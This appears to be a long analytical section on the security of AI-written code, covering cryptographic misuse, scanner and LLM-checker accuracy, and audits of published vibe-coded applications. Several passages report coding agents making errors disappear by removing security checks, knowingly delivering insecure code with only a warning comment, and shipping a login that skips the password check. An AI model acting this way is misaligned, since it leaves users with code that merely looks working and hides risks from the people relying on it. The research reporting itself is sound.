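The wording of a prompt can also exclude a protection that the code needs. ChatGPT first recommended bcrypt to two of Yardim's students, but they wanted to avoid an outside library. One asked how to hash a password with a random salt in plain Java, and received salted SHA-256. The other wrote "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password", and received SHA-256 without a salt. Yardim and colleagues suspect that the salt was missing because the second student had asked only about hashing. Both answers were weak for storing passwords because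 they used a single fast hash. PBKDF2, which is in Java's standard library, would have solved the problem, but the students would have had to know about it to ask for it.

### Knowing what to ask for

People who don't know that their code needs a guarantee won't ask for it, so those who would benefit most from a security instruction are the least likely to give one. Even professionals seldom give one. In Mousavi and colleagues' Copilot experiment, only two of the 44 developers raised security with the assistant on their own initiative.

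A rough calculation shows how much this limits the benefit. GPT-5.5's misuse rate was 36.6% without a security instruction and 17.7% with one. If a share a of users give the instruction, the average misuse rate is

a × 17.7% + (1 − a) × 36.6%

An instruction that works well can still do little for the security of code in general if hardly anyone uses it. If only two users in 44 give the instruction, the average is 35.7%, hardly better than if nobody did. If the assistant always added the instruction itself, the average would be 17.7%. The two figures come from different studies and from simple tasks, so this is only an illustration.

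Assistants can help people who know that their code needs a security guarantee but don't know how to provide it. One of Yardim's students had never heard of salting, but asked ChatGPT for secure password storage, copied the answer and scored six out of seven. Someone who thought of password storage as "just to store information in tables", as one of Naiakshina's first students did, would not have asked for it to be secure.

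Even people who ask for security may stop too early. The developers in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* thought they were following best practices, so they had no reason to ask for anything better. Asking for a general review can help somewhat, but Copilot's reviews missed several flaws in login programs.

A standard list of requirements reduces the problem, because one expert can write it and thousands of people can use it without understanding every item. Andročec's paragraph, one such list, covers guarantees that most web applications need, but it can't contain rules that depend on a particular application's purpose.

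Suppose a clinic asks an agent to build a booking system. The receptionist should see every patient's appointments but not their diagnoses, while a doctor should see both for some patients. The rule "Users can act only on their own resources" doesn't describe these permissions, so somebody has to tell the agent who may see what. If the agent followed the rule literally, the receptionist couldn't do the job. If it gave all staff the same access to make the system work, the receptionist could read the diagnoses.

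### Secure defaults in the assistant

Making security the default could help people who don't ask for it. An AI company could add a standard security instruction to every request for code, or train its models to behave as if they had received one. Andročec recommends that organisations put such instructions into their prompt templates and the configuration files of their coding agents. This would help employees who never think about security, but somebody at the organisation would have to set it up. A default from the AI company would also reach people who work alone.

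The password studies show why it matters that protection is a default and not just an option. Spring includes password functions, but none of the five uninstructed students who used the framework called them. Of the five instructed students who used it, three did, and all three scored six. An optional security mode in an assistant would probably have the same weakness, since only people already thinking about security would turn it on.

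Andročec's results suggest that a security default would need to fit the program. A standard paragraph about security added to every request could give a simple calculator a login system and several packages it doesn't need. A better default would have the assistant first work out what the program has to protect, then choose packages without known flaws where possible and explain any protection it left out.

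Defaults also have to remain effective when users try to bypass them. Assistants recommended secure options to several of Yardim's students, who ignored the advice or asked for something easier when a library wouldn't install. Yardim and colleagues propose that assistants warn people who ask for a less secure alternative. A warning would help more if it came with a secure option that avoided the original problem, such as Java's built-in PBKDF2 for students who couldn't install bcrypt.

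Good defaults could probably remove most of the need to ask for standard protections such as salted passwords, secure cookies and hostname verification. Access rules are harder, because the model may need information that only the user has. But a user doesn't need security training to answer a question such as "Should the receptionist be able to read the diagnoses?" If the assistant asked this before writing the booking system, the user wouldn't have to raise the subject. The assistant would still have to choose the right questions, and the agents in SusVibes were poor at predicting which flaws a task was likely to produce.

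## Whether tools and reviewers catch the errors

If neither the user nor the prompt makes code secure, a later check might still catch the mistakes. To replace a non-expert's judgement, the check has to find the serious flaws and also raise few false alarms, because someone who can't judge code can't tell which warnings to ignore.

### Encryption programs in Rust

In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang asked three models for programs that encrypt and decrypt data in Rust, a language with an unusually strict compiler. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder, all of which have much stronger successors. Each prompt named a library and one of two authenticated encryption algorithms, AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305:

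3 models × 2 algorithms × 4 prompts × 10 samples = 240 programs

Only 56 of the programs (23.3%) compiled.

| Prompt | Compiled, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Task only | 21 |
| Task with a list of security mistakes to avoid | 17 |
| Task with general requirements | 14 |
| Three questions about security, then the task | 4 |

The most common reason programs failed to compile, at 41%, was a call to a function the researchers classed as invented. But their own prompt recommends one of their examples, generate_nonce, and one of the programs that compiled uses it. Some of the failed programs may therefore have had a smaller problem, such as a missing import. A coding agent could use the compiler's errors to try again, so the low compilation rate matters less today than the flaws in the programs that did compile.

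The sample is also effectively closer to 24 independent programs than to 240. The researchers generated ten programs for each of 24 combinations of model, algorithm and prompt, and they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. At that setting a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the ten programs for each combination may be nearly identical.

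### Why the compiler can't detect a repeated nonce

Rust's compiler checks that a nonce has the right length, because the length is part of its type. It doesn't check that the nonce is new, because that depends on what the program has done before. A program can generate a random nonce, store it in a variable and use that variable for two messages. Each call to the encryption function is valid by itself, so the program compiles and both messages decrypt correctly. A stricter library could use Rust's ownership rules to forbid a second use of the same variable, but the compiler still couldn't determine whether two variables will hold the same bytes, or whether the program used the same nonce yesterday.

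One of the 56 compiled programs reused a nonce. Gemini wrote that program in response to the prompt that began with a question about how to generate nonces securely.

The researchers then ran CodeQL, GitHub's general-purpose static analysis tool, on the compiled programs. It raised two alerts, both on the same program and both false. The program created a nonce filled with zeros and overwrote it with random bytes on the next line, which is normal in Rust. CodeQL treated the zeros as a hard-coded value.

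### What the 57% contains

The researchers also built their own checker, with nine rules for this kind of code. It flagged 32 of the 56 programs, or 57%, all for the same medium-severity problem: the program stopped if encryption or decryption failed. Someone could crash a server that contained such code by sending it a malformed message, but this would not expose or alter anyone's data. Stopping on failure is a common shortcut in short example programs. None of DeepSeek's 20 compiled programs had the problem, compared with 32 of the other 36.

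Two of the 32 programs, or 3.6% of those that compiled, had a serious flaw. The flaws were the reused nonce and a key written into the code. The 95% confidence interval is 1.0% to 12.1%, and would be wider if it allowed for near-identical samples. The 3.6% rate is far below the misuse rates in the Java studies, probably in part because the prompts already specified an authenticated algorithm and a suitable library.

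CodeQL therefore had only two serious flaws to find. A scanner that catches half of such flaws would miss both a quarter of the time, so two flaws are too few to show how often CodeQL fails. Missing the key is the more worrying error, because CodeQL has a rule for hard-coded cryptographic values, the same rule that produced the false alarms.

The purpose-built checker also misses some errors. It found 14 of 18 known misuses that the researchers had translated from a Java benchmark. It missed keys and initialization vectors that reached the encryption function indirectly, for example through another variable. Elsayed and colleagues manually confirmed everything it flagged in the AI-written programs, but they do not report a manual search for flaws it missed.

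### What scanners cover

CodeQL finds many other flaws in AI-written code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) used it on 2,000 programs in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, and CodeQL reported weaknesses in nearly all ten scenarios.

CodeQL's coverage of cryptography is less complete. Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, compared four tools against a list of 14 kinds of misuse. CodeQL covers five of them, according to its documentation. It was the only tool that looked for programs that accept a login token without verifying it. But only Gopher, a research tool, looked for any mistakes in password-based key derivation, such as a predictable salt. A developer who ran CodeQL alone could get a clean report on a program that stores passwords badly.

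In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report that CodeQL found none of 90 flaws that their own tool had confirmed. They founded the company that makes the tool, so they have an interest in this result. Many of the flaws were arithmetic errors in C that could make a program reserve too little memory. CodeQL's rules for such errors look for a path from an attacker's input to the calculation, and a short function written for a benchmark may not contain one. CodeQL might do better on the same function inside a complete program.

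### Language models as checkers

A language model doesn't need a separate rule for every mistake, so it might recognise misuse that a scanner misses. *Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024) compared GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with CryptoGuard, CogniCrypt and the commercial scanner Snyk Code on two sets of Java programs with known answers.

| | CryptoAPI-Bench: misuses found (of 144) | CryptoAPI-Bench: sound programs flagged (of 37) | OWASP: misuses found (of 477) | OWASP: sound programs flagged (of 498) |
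|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini beat the other tools on the first benchmark, because it had the highest F-score. This score combines precision P, the share of alerts that are right, with recall R, the share of misuses found:

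F = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

GPT-4o-mini had an F-score of 87.6% and CryptoGuard 84.8%, but GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged every sound program in both benchmarks. A tool that flagged every program would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 144 / 181 = 79.6%, which gives an F-score of 88.6%, higher than that of any tool tested.

The fraction from Bayes' rule in the section on non-experts gives a better comparison. Here it shows how much an alert raises the odds that a program is flawed:

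P(alert if flawed) / P(alert if sound)

On the OWASP programs, this ratio is 91.6% / 5.4% = 17 for CryptoGuard, so its alerts are strong evidence of a flaw. The ratio is 1 for GPT-4o-mini, so its alerts provide no information. Masood and Vargas Martin found that the model often reported general recommendations as misuses, especially for longer programs. They argue that missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm. That may be true for an expert who can dismiss false alarms, but a non-expert would have to change every program, including the sound ones.

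CryptoGuard overlooks the outdated cipher DES if a programmer writes its name in lower case. In a test with 30 disguised examples, GPT-4o-mini flagged all 29 misuses but also the one sound example. Its explanations were sometimes better than its verdicts. For example, it correctly explained a misuse in which the code turned "AES" into "DES" by replacing a letter.

### Giving the model rules and context

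The same model, GPT-4o-mini, did much better in *CRYPTBARA*, where Cho, Yu and Woo combined it with a static analysis program that traces where each key, salt and setting comes from, even through several functions. The model receives the code, the results of this analysis, a list of 11 rules and an instruction not to assume that the code contains a misuse. It answers five times, and the majority answer is used.

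The researchers tested each part on short Python files, 96 with a misuse and 540 without.

| Given to the model | Misuses found (of 96) | Sound files flagged (of 540) |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 70 | 1 |
| Code and where its values come from | 65 | 2 |
| Code and rules | 89 | 7 |
| All three | 94 | 7 |

Most of the difference came from the rules, as it did when Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of misuse patterns before it wrote code. GPT-4o-mini also raised almost no false alarms here, even when given only the code. The files were short and in a different language, and the wording of the prompt may have mattered too. A model's results as a checker in one study are therefore a poor guide to how it will do with another prompt.

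On more complicated files from real projects, the full system found 21 of 26 misuses and flagged 3 of 21 sound files. This false alarm rate looks modest but could be a problem in practice, because most files may be sound. Suppose someone checks 1,000 files and 5% have a misuse:

flawed files flagged = 50 × 21/26 = 40

sound files flagged = 950 × 3/21 = 136

share of alerts that are right = 40 / (40 + 136) = 23%

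With the error rates from the short files, 80% of the alerts would be right. The real figure is uncertain because the higher false alarm rate comes from only 21 files.

Cho and colleagues also ran the system on popular Python projects, where it flagged 172 potential misuses. The researchers reviewed these by hand and reported the 22 that seemed exploitable to the projects' developers. By August 2025, the developers had fixed four, were discussing 11 and had decided not to fix the other seven because the risk was low. The unreported alerts weren't necessarily wrong, but experts still had to decide which of the 172 mattered.

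The rules can become outdated. The published list accepts 100,000 iterations of PBKDF2, but one of the four fixed misuses was in a program that used exactly that number. The researchers cited newer guidance that calls for 600,000, and the developers raised the count to 800,000.

### Models that review their own code

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that a non-expert who writes code with a model will probably use a model to review it too. To imitate such a user, the researchers had Claude Code review nine AI-written scripts and list at most five vulnerabilities in each. They point out that this isn't equivalent to an expert review. The user also can't tell from a list limited to five whether there is a sixth vulnerability. Copilot's reviews of login programs had a similar problem, because they gave sound advice but missed several flaws.

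Blain and Noiseux tested self-review more directly by asking five models to review the security of 89 flawed programs, with each model reviewing only the programs it had written. The models identified 70 of the programs (79%) as vulnerable, including all 17 of Mistral Large's and 12 of GPT-4o's 18.

The researchers conclude that models have knowledge of these flaws but don't use it when they write code. This fits the finding that a plain security instruction halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate. But the test included no sound programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. GPT-4o-mini called every program vulnerable in Masood and Vargas Martin's study. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably recognise more of the flaws in their own code. A test of them would still need sound programs for comparison.

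*SPLASH* (2026) also argues that models have security knowledge that stays inactive while they write. Its method has a model read the finished program twice, once as a security reviewer and once as a style reviewer. For each token, a word or piece of a word, it calculates

log P(token | security review) − log P(token | style review)

A strongly negative value marks a place where the model would have written different code for security, not just for neatness. This could help a non-expert find the suspicious lines, but they would still need to know what to do about them.

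A model that reasons before answering can review its code before the user sees it, but it can still miss flaws. *SecReason* (2026) tested models whose full reasoning is visible, which excludes GPT and Gemini. On one benchmark, between 13.2% and 35.6% of their working programs were insecure. Mentioning security in the reasoning did not reliably prevent this. *SecReason* attributes the failures to a lack of outside feedback, since a model checking its own draft can repeat the oversight that caused the flaw. It proposes running a separate analyser on the draft while the model is still reasoning and adding the analyser's warnings to the reasoning.

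### Developers with an AI checker

Benchmarks give every program a correct label, but developers have to decide for themselves whether an alert is right. In *Closing the Gap*, Sivaraman, Saldivar and colleagues (2025) watched 17 professional developers use DeepVulGuard, a Microsoft research tool that finds vulnerabilities in the editor and suggests fixes. The developers ran it on 24 of their own projects, with 1.7 million lines of code, and it produced 170 alerts and 50 suggested fixes.

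The developers gave direct feedback on 51 alerts from the version that used a language model as a filter, and considered 18% of them useful. In 51% of cases, the tool lacked context. For example, it warned that an attacker could redirect users to another site, but the developer knew that the address came from an internal database that outsiders couldn't change. In the other 31%, it mistook harmless code for a known flaw, for instance by treating ordinary constant text as a password.

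Of the 24 suggested fixes discussed, 25% were judged useful. About a fifth did not fix the vulnerability, and 8% fixed it but broke something else. One fix used the same insecure function that its alert had flagged.

These developers had a median of 11 years' experience, and more than half had expertise in building static analysis tools. They could reject a bad alert because they knew their own software. Someone who had vibe coded the same program might not know where the address came from or why it mattered. Even so, 59% of the participants said they would keep using the tool, and some found that comparing the old code with the fix helped them understand the problem.

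The tool is much weaker than today's coding agents, which can read a whole project and would probably avoid many of the errors caused by missing context. *Closing the Gap* also can't show how many flaws the tool missed, because the developers judged only what it reported.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

A scanner or reviewer can overlook a flaw, but a machine-checked proof can rule out a class of flaws for every possible input. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, checks every step. If the checker is sound, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the code or the proof.

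This could be very useful for AI-written code, because people would have to judge only the specification, which can be much shorter than the program. But a program can meet its specification and still be insecure. For example, encryption code that uses ECB mode meets the correctness equation from the first section, so proving only that equation would not rule out ECB. A better specification would require security in the guessing game. A proof of that normally assumes that the underlying cipher is secure and that nonces never repeat. The rest of the program then has to keep nonces from repeating, even after a restart or when two servers share a key.

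Other guarantees are easy to leave out. A specification of which passwords a login function accepts doesn't cover how long the function takes, so it would allow the timing flaw that an agent introduced in Django. A proof could show that the clinic's booking system follows its access rules, but not that the rules are right. For example, the rules might wrongly let the receptionist read diagnoses. If a model writes the specification as well as the code, a non-expert has to find out what the specification omits.

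The flaws that Blain and Noiseux call formally proven show how much depends on the exact statement. Their tool uses Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. For a function that reserves memory for n numbers of four bytes each, the question is whether some n satisfies

(4 × n) mod 2³² < n

Z3 can return n = 2³⁰ + 1. Multiplying this by 4 gives 2³² + 4, which becomes 4 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the function would reserve four bytes for more than a billion numbers.

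This n certainly causes an overflow in 32-bit arithmetic, but the overflow may not happen in a real program. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, where this n doesn't cause an overflow, and another part of the program might reject such a large n. The researchers did trigger real faults with six of the seven flaws they tried to reproduce. If Z3 had found that no n satisfies the formula, this would have proved that the overflow can't happen in 32-bit arithmetic, but it would have proved nothing about the function's other behaviour.

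### Expert review of Cloudflare's library

The public history of Cloudflare's OAuth library contains many of the prompts as well as the code changes, so it shows which errors specialists can catch in AI-written code.

One mistake they caught concerned access tokens, random strings that a program presents to prove it has permission. The library encrypts some of its data so that only someone with a valid token can read it, even if a thief copies the whole database. Claude's first version protected the encryption key with a SHA-256 hash of the token. But the library already stored that hash in the database as the token's identifier, so the thief could have decrypted the data, even though all the functions would have worked normally.

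An engineer noticed and asked for a different calculation. Claude then proposed PBKDF2 with 100,000 iterations, which the engineer also rejected. Slow hashing protects guessable passwords, but a long random token doesn't need it. The final version uses a faster keyed hash with a hard-coded constant.

A rule-based scanner could easily get this wrong. The flawed version used a sound hash function on a secret value, which broke no obvious rule. The final version has a constant where a key usually goes. Many scanners flag that, but here the constant doesn't have to be secret because the token is. Judging either version requires knowing what the rest of the library stores and what each value is for.

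The same process missed a more basic mistake. After a user approves access, an OAuth server sends the user's browser to the application's address. The server has to check that the application registered this address in advance. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the library made this check only at a later step and omitted the more important one at the start. With some applications, an attacker who lured a user to a malicious website could have stolen the user's credentials and impersonated the user.

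The library's author had thought a lot about this requirement during the design. According to the advisory, "he knew what he was doing but flubbed it". A second advisory from the same day, OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), describes a way to skip PKCE, the protection missing from all the login programs in Mousavi and colleagues' Copilot experiment. Cloudflare fixed both flaws in version 0.0.5.

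Reviewing every line, as Cloudflare said experts did, is a poor way to find a missing check because there is no line to read. The flaw also can't confidently be blamed on AI, because the advisory calls it a well-known mistake and there is no version written by the same engineers without AI for comparison.

Tests based on the standard would have been more likely to catch it. The library's early tests covered mostly ordinary use. The standard explicitly requires that a request with an unregistered address be refused, and a test for that refusal would have failed immediately. In the comment that Willison reproduced, Varda said the library took only a few days to build with AI. Some of the time saved could go into writing such tests. Once a specialist has written them for a standard like OAuth, a non-expert can run them on any library that implements that standard.

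## Flaws found in software already in use

Benchmarks and experiments can't measure how much insecure code reaches real users, because developers may test, repair or abandon a program before they release it. A few teams have therefore looked for flaws in published AI-written software. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the most thorough of these studies.

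### How the researchers found 9,041 applications

Vibe-coded applications are not labeled as such, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of two tools. Claude Code leaves a configuration folder in a project, and Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a description, leaves its name in the page's metadata. The search returned 74,800 projects. After removing tutorials, undocumented projects, and very small or very large projects, they had 38,078.

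The researchers then checked who had saved the code. Changes to a GitHub project are saved in sets called commits, and many AI tools sign theirs. The researchers counted a project as vibe-coded if its first commit had an AI signature and at least 90% of its commits and 90% of its lines did too. This left 9,041 applications.

The signatures can't show whether anyone read the code. A specialist who checked every line would still count as a vibe coder if Claude Code committed the changes, while someone who pasted in code from a chat window without reading it would not. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and took 8.4 days from first commit to last, which suggests that most of these projects had little review.

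About 96% of the projects were web applications, and 984 of those were online at a working address. The researchers chose 200 of the 984 at random to audit.

### The audit

The coding agents GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, each reviewed every application twice, once with each of two sets of security-review instructions. The 800 reports contained 11,150 alleged flaws, many of them the same flaw in different words.

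| Stage | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| Raw reports | 11,150 |
| Duplicates merged, and only flaws from AI-written commits kept | 2,125 |
| Confirmed by an agent that tried to show each flaw was exploitable | 1,287 |
| Confirmed by both human reviewers | 1,186 |

In the third stage, an agent checked whether a user's input could reach the vulnerable code and sent harmless probes to the live site. Two authors then independently read the agent's report and the code and examined the site. A flaw counted only if both judged it exploitable. They agreed closely, though both had read the agent's report and could have repeated its mistakes. The procedure is still much stricter than counting scanner alerts.

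The audit could also have missed flaws. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the results, and found nothing that the audit had missed. Deng and colleagues conclude that the miss rate is below 15%. This comes from a rule for events that never occur in n trials:

upper 95% limit = 3 / n = 3 / 20 = 15%

But n is the number of projects, so the limit applies to the share of projects in which such reviewers would find something new, not to the share of flaws missed. The second check was on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop, where the audit found 95.7% of the known flaws. The models may have seen many of these flaws in training, although some became public after the training.

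### What was wrong with the applications

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%; 95% confidence interval 86% to 94%) had at least one confirmed flaw. The median among those 182 was six flaws. The authors rated about two thirds of all the flaws as critical or high in severity.

| Type of flaw | Flaws | Critical | Critical or high | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 339 | 71 | 79% | 64% |
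| Injection | 199 | 32 | 74% | 54% |
| Authentication | 176 | 47 | 71% | 51.5% |
| Cryptography | 112 | 52 | 79% | 36.5% |
| Misconfiguration | 108 | 12 | 56% | 36.5% |
| Supply chain | 73 | 5 | 62% | 28% |
| Four other types | 179 | 0 | 26% | (not combined) |

Access control, authentication and cryptography together account for 627 of the 1,186 flaws, just over half. Most of the access control flaws were missing or incomplete checks, and 261 of the 339 were in server-side code. A healthcare provider's platform, for example, exposed a large amount of customer information. Deng and colleagues also cite a 2025 public record about sites built with Lovable. The sites' databases did not sufficiently restrict who could read which rows, so people who had not logged in could read other users' data.

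Cryptographic flaws made up 9% of the total but nearly a quarter of the critical ones. More than half of the critical cryptographic flaws were in configuration files. This suggests that exposed keys and passwords were a bigger problem than faulty encryption, although the published table doesn't separate the two. Some leaked secrets appear in the supply chain category instead, along with third-party packages that have known flaws.

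Larger vibe-coded applications had more flaws in total but fewer per line. Those with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 flaws each, or 0.85 per 1,000 lines, while those with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, or 0.22 per 1,000.

### How the flaws arise

For each flaw, the two authors read the code, its comments and the commits that produced it, then described how the flaw arose. They grouped these descriptions by cause, which gave eight causes.

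| Cause | Flaws | An example from the applications |
|---|---|---|
| A security rule that nobody stated | 658 | Text from outside went into a page without filtering |
| A design meant for a demonstration | 174 | "Encryption" of login tokens was only Base64 encoding |
| A protection added in one place only | 110 | A new key check left 11 older functions open |
| A repair that weakened a protection | 100 | A login error led to a bypass with fixed credentials |
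| A step left to the user | 72 | Database backups went into a public project |
| A postponed task that the agent forgot | 50 | Login did not check the password |
| An invented technical fact | 13 | The code called an encryption function that doesn't exist |
| An insecure instruction | 9 | The project's guide asked for a Caesar cipher to hide a key |

The largest group fits Lu and colleagues' finding that, on cryptographic tasks, models failed most often when the request didn't state the security requirements. But the researchers who classified these flaws usually saw only the project and its history, not the conversation with the agent. They counted an instruction as the cause only if the project files or comments preserved it, so their count of nine such cases is probably too low. Some of the 658 users may have asked for a shortcut that the table attributes to an unstated rule.

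A particular danger of vibe coding is that repairs can weaken a protection. A user who judges a program by running it sees a failed login or a blocked request as a fault and asks the agent to fix it. The agent can make the error disappear by removing the security check as well as by fixing the underlying problem.

In the public backups, the passwords had the format of bcrypt hashes, so the agent had apparently stored them properly. But it then wrote a backup of the database into the project folder and relied on the user to keep that file private. When the user published it, anyone could read the names and email addresses and start guessing passwords against the hashes.

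### Running the same tasks again

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the flaws would come back. They picked 70, restored each project to its state before the flaw and asked an agent for the same feature. The basic setup was GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with a short request such as a non-expert might write. Seven other setups each changed one thing, and every combination ran three times:

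70 flaws × 8 setups × 3 runs = 1,680 runs

| Change to the basic setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
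| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

With only 70 different flaws, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The two largest improvements seem less likely to be, and a non-expert could make either change. But wording alone doesn't reliably prevent flaws. In CIPHER, the neutral prompts already asked for production-ready code, and about 74% of the programs still had a flaw.

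The detailed technical request did the most harm. Based on the agents' records, the researchers think it led the agents to follow the specification literally and use less of their own security judgement. This was not a test of security expertise, because the researchers made sure that no prompt revealed the security requirement, which an expert would have added. The result is therefore not evidence against the experience view, even though that view might seem to predict the opposite.

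In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent had identified the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often left a warning or a code comment instead of a fix, which is little help to people who don't read the code.

### What is missing without human-written applications

The 91% figure shows that insecure vibe-coded applications are common on the public internet. It doesn't show that AI made them less secure, because Deng and colleagues audited only applications written with AI. Before AI assistants existed, 88% of the Android apps that Egele and colleagues analysed broke at least one cryptographic rule. The two percentages measure different things, but the second shows that a rate around 90% is possible without AI.

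Deng and colleagues cite OWASP reference figures in which access control flaws affect 3.7% of applications, compared with 64% in their own sample. They warn against comparing the figures directly because the applications and detection methods were very different. Four AI audits and a human review will find flaws that a routine scan misses.

A useful comparison would need human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose, by developers of similar skill. The same auditors would have to examine both sets without knowing which was which. Even this comparison would leave out people who couldn't have built anything without AI.

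*SWE-chat* does include human-written code. It ran a scanner before and after each commit and counted the new findings:

| Who wrote the commit | New scanner findings per 1,000 committed lines |
|---|---|
| Agent (vibe-coded) | 0.47 |
| Agent and person together | 0.15 |
| Person only | 0.12 |

The gap is large, but it may partly reflect which tasks people gave to agents, because the commits were not matched. The low rate for joint work still fits the experience view, which holds that human involvement filters out bad suggestions.

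### Snippets from the first AI assistants

In an earlier study of smaller pieces of code, *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot". They kept files with comments crediting an AI tool and projects described as written entirely by one, but excluded programming exercises. This left 733 snippets, most of them from 2022 and 2023. Copilot had written 672, and two similar tools had written the rest.

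The researchers ran CodeQL and a second scanner on each snippet, then checked the warnings by hand. In files that were only partly AI-written, they counted a weakness only if a comment credited the tool with that part. They found weaknesses in 200 of the 733 snippets, with rates of 29.5% for Python and 24.2% for JavaScript.

Weak randomness was the most common problem, accounting for 114 of the 628 weaknesses. It is serious when the random value is a key or a login token but harmless when the value decides where an enemy appears in a game, and games made up 16% of the Python files. Fu and colleagues also found 22 hard-coded passwords or other credentials, 13 access control weaknesses, five faults in certificate checking and three uses of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. Some entries on their list, such as unused code and calls with the wrong number of arguments, are ordinary programming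 errors. The share of snippets with a real security problem is therefore probably lower than the headline figures.

On the other hand, scanners miss many access control mistakes, and the sample depends on people choosing to credit an AI tool. Most of the projects were small and had few followers. A later study by Schreiber and Tippe covered 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), it found a detectable flaw in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. Differences in scanners, rules and samples could explain the gap between 27% and 12%, so the two figures don't show that AI-written code improved.

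Fu and colleagues also asked Copilot's chat assistant to repair 295 of the weaknesses. It removed 19.3% with its built-in fix command. When the request included the scanners' warnings, it removed 55.5%, as judged by the same scanners.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

A research group at Georgia Tech starts from the other end, with vulnerabilities that somebody has already reported. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* goes through public records such as CVEs, which are numbered entries for particular vulnerabilities in particular products. The project's description of its method sets out these steps:

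1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Use the project's history to find the commits that last changed the faulty lines.
3. Check those commits for signs of about 40 AI tools, such as a named co-author or a bot's email address.
4. Have a language model judge whether the AI-signed commit really introduced the vulnerability.

The dashboard count for May 2025 to 24 March 2026 was 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them critical or high in severity. That is tiny beside the 46,831 records scanned, but only 24% of those had a fix that the researchers could trace:

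78 / (46,831 × 0.24) = 0.7%

If the 78 attributions are right, this is a lower bound on AI's share of traceable vulnerabilities. It doesn't measure how often AI writes vulnerable code, because many newly published vulnerabilities are in code that people wrote years ago. AI's share would therefore start low even if its code were much worse than theirs.

The true number is almost certainly higher than 78, because many tools leave no signature and some developers remove the signatures they find. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, estimates five to ten times as many, or roughly 400 to 700. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that relies heavily on vibe coding. It has more than 300 security advisories, but only about 20 could be tied to an AI tool. Zhao's estimate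 is an informed guess, because nobody can check whether AI wrote code that has no signature.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. The project acknowledges that its history search may identify the wrong commit and that its language model may misclassify borderline cases. An AI signature also doesn't show who made the bad decision, since a person may have asked the AI for it.

The count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, more than in all of 2025, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. Wider use of AI tools probably explains at least part of this rise. Claude Code appears most often in the list, but Zhao attributes this mainly to its consistent signatures, so the figures can't be used to rank the tools.

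Zhao also argues that models repeat the same mistakes in many projects, so an attacker who discovers one flawed pattern can search for it in thousands of other projects. Supporters of the optimistic view make the reverse argument, that correcting a model improves the code of everyone who uses it, but the correction doesn't repair programs already in use.

### Protections that looked complete

Some of the recorded flaws are in the code that was supposed to provide protection. One of the 200 applications that Deng and colleagues audited had a login page that asked for an email address and password. The server looked up the email address but never checked the password, because the database had no field for one yet. The agent had left a comment saying that the check should come later, followed by "For now, just log them in." The application went online without the check. Unlike most flaws in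 this area, this one would have been exposed by a single login attempt with a wrong password.

Another application was supposed to keep its secrets in encrypted storage, but the agent had called createCipherGCM, a function that doesn't exist in the standard JavaScript cryptography library it was using. In Rust, such a call stops the program from compiling, as it did in many of Elsayed and colleagues' tests. In JavaScript, the call fails only when it runs. Here the surrounding error handling hid the failure, so the application kept working without effective encryption. The researchers found both flaws in their audit but do not report whether the owners fixed them.

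OpenClaw had two flaws with known fixes. Its users can give the agent instructions through chat services, and an allowlist is meant to limit this to named people. In versions before 2026.2.22, the connection to the chat service Feishu checked the list against display names as well as permanent user IDs. People can change their display names, so a stranger could pass as somebody on the list.

In the connection to Synology Chat, an empty allowlist let everyone in instead of blocking everyone. This flaw affected versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23, so the release that fixed the first allowlist had a different flaw in this one. In both cases, the owner's messages would have worked normally. Georgia Tech SSLab attributes both flaws to Claude Code based on signed commits and a language model's review, but does not identify who discovered them in its entries.

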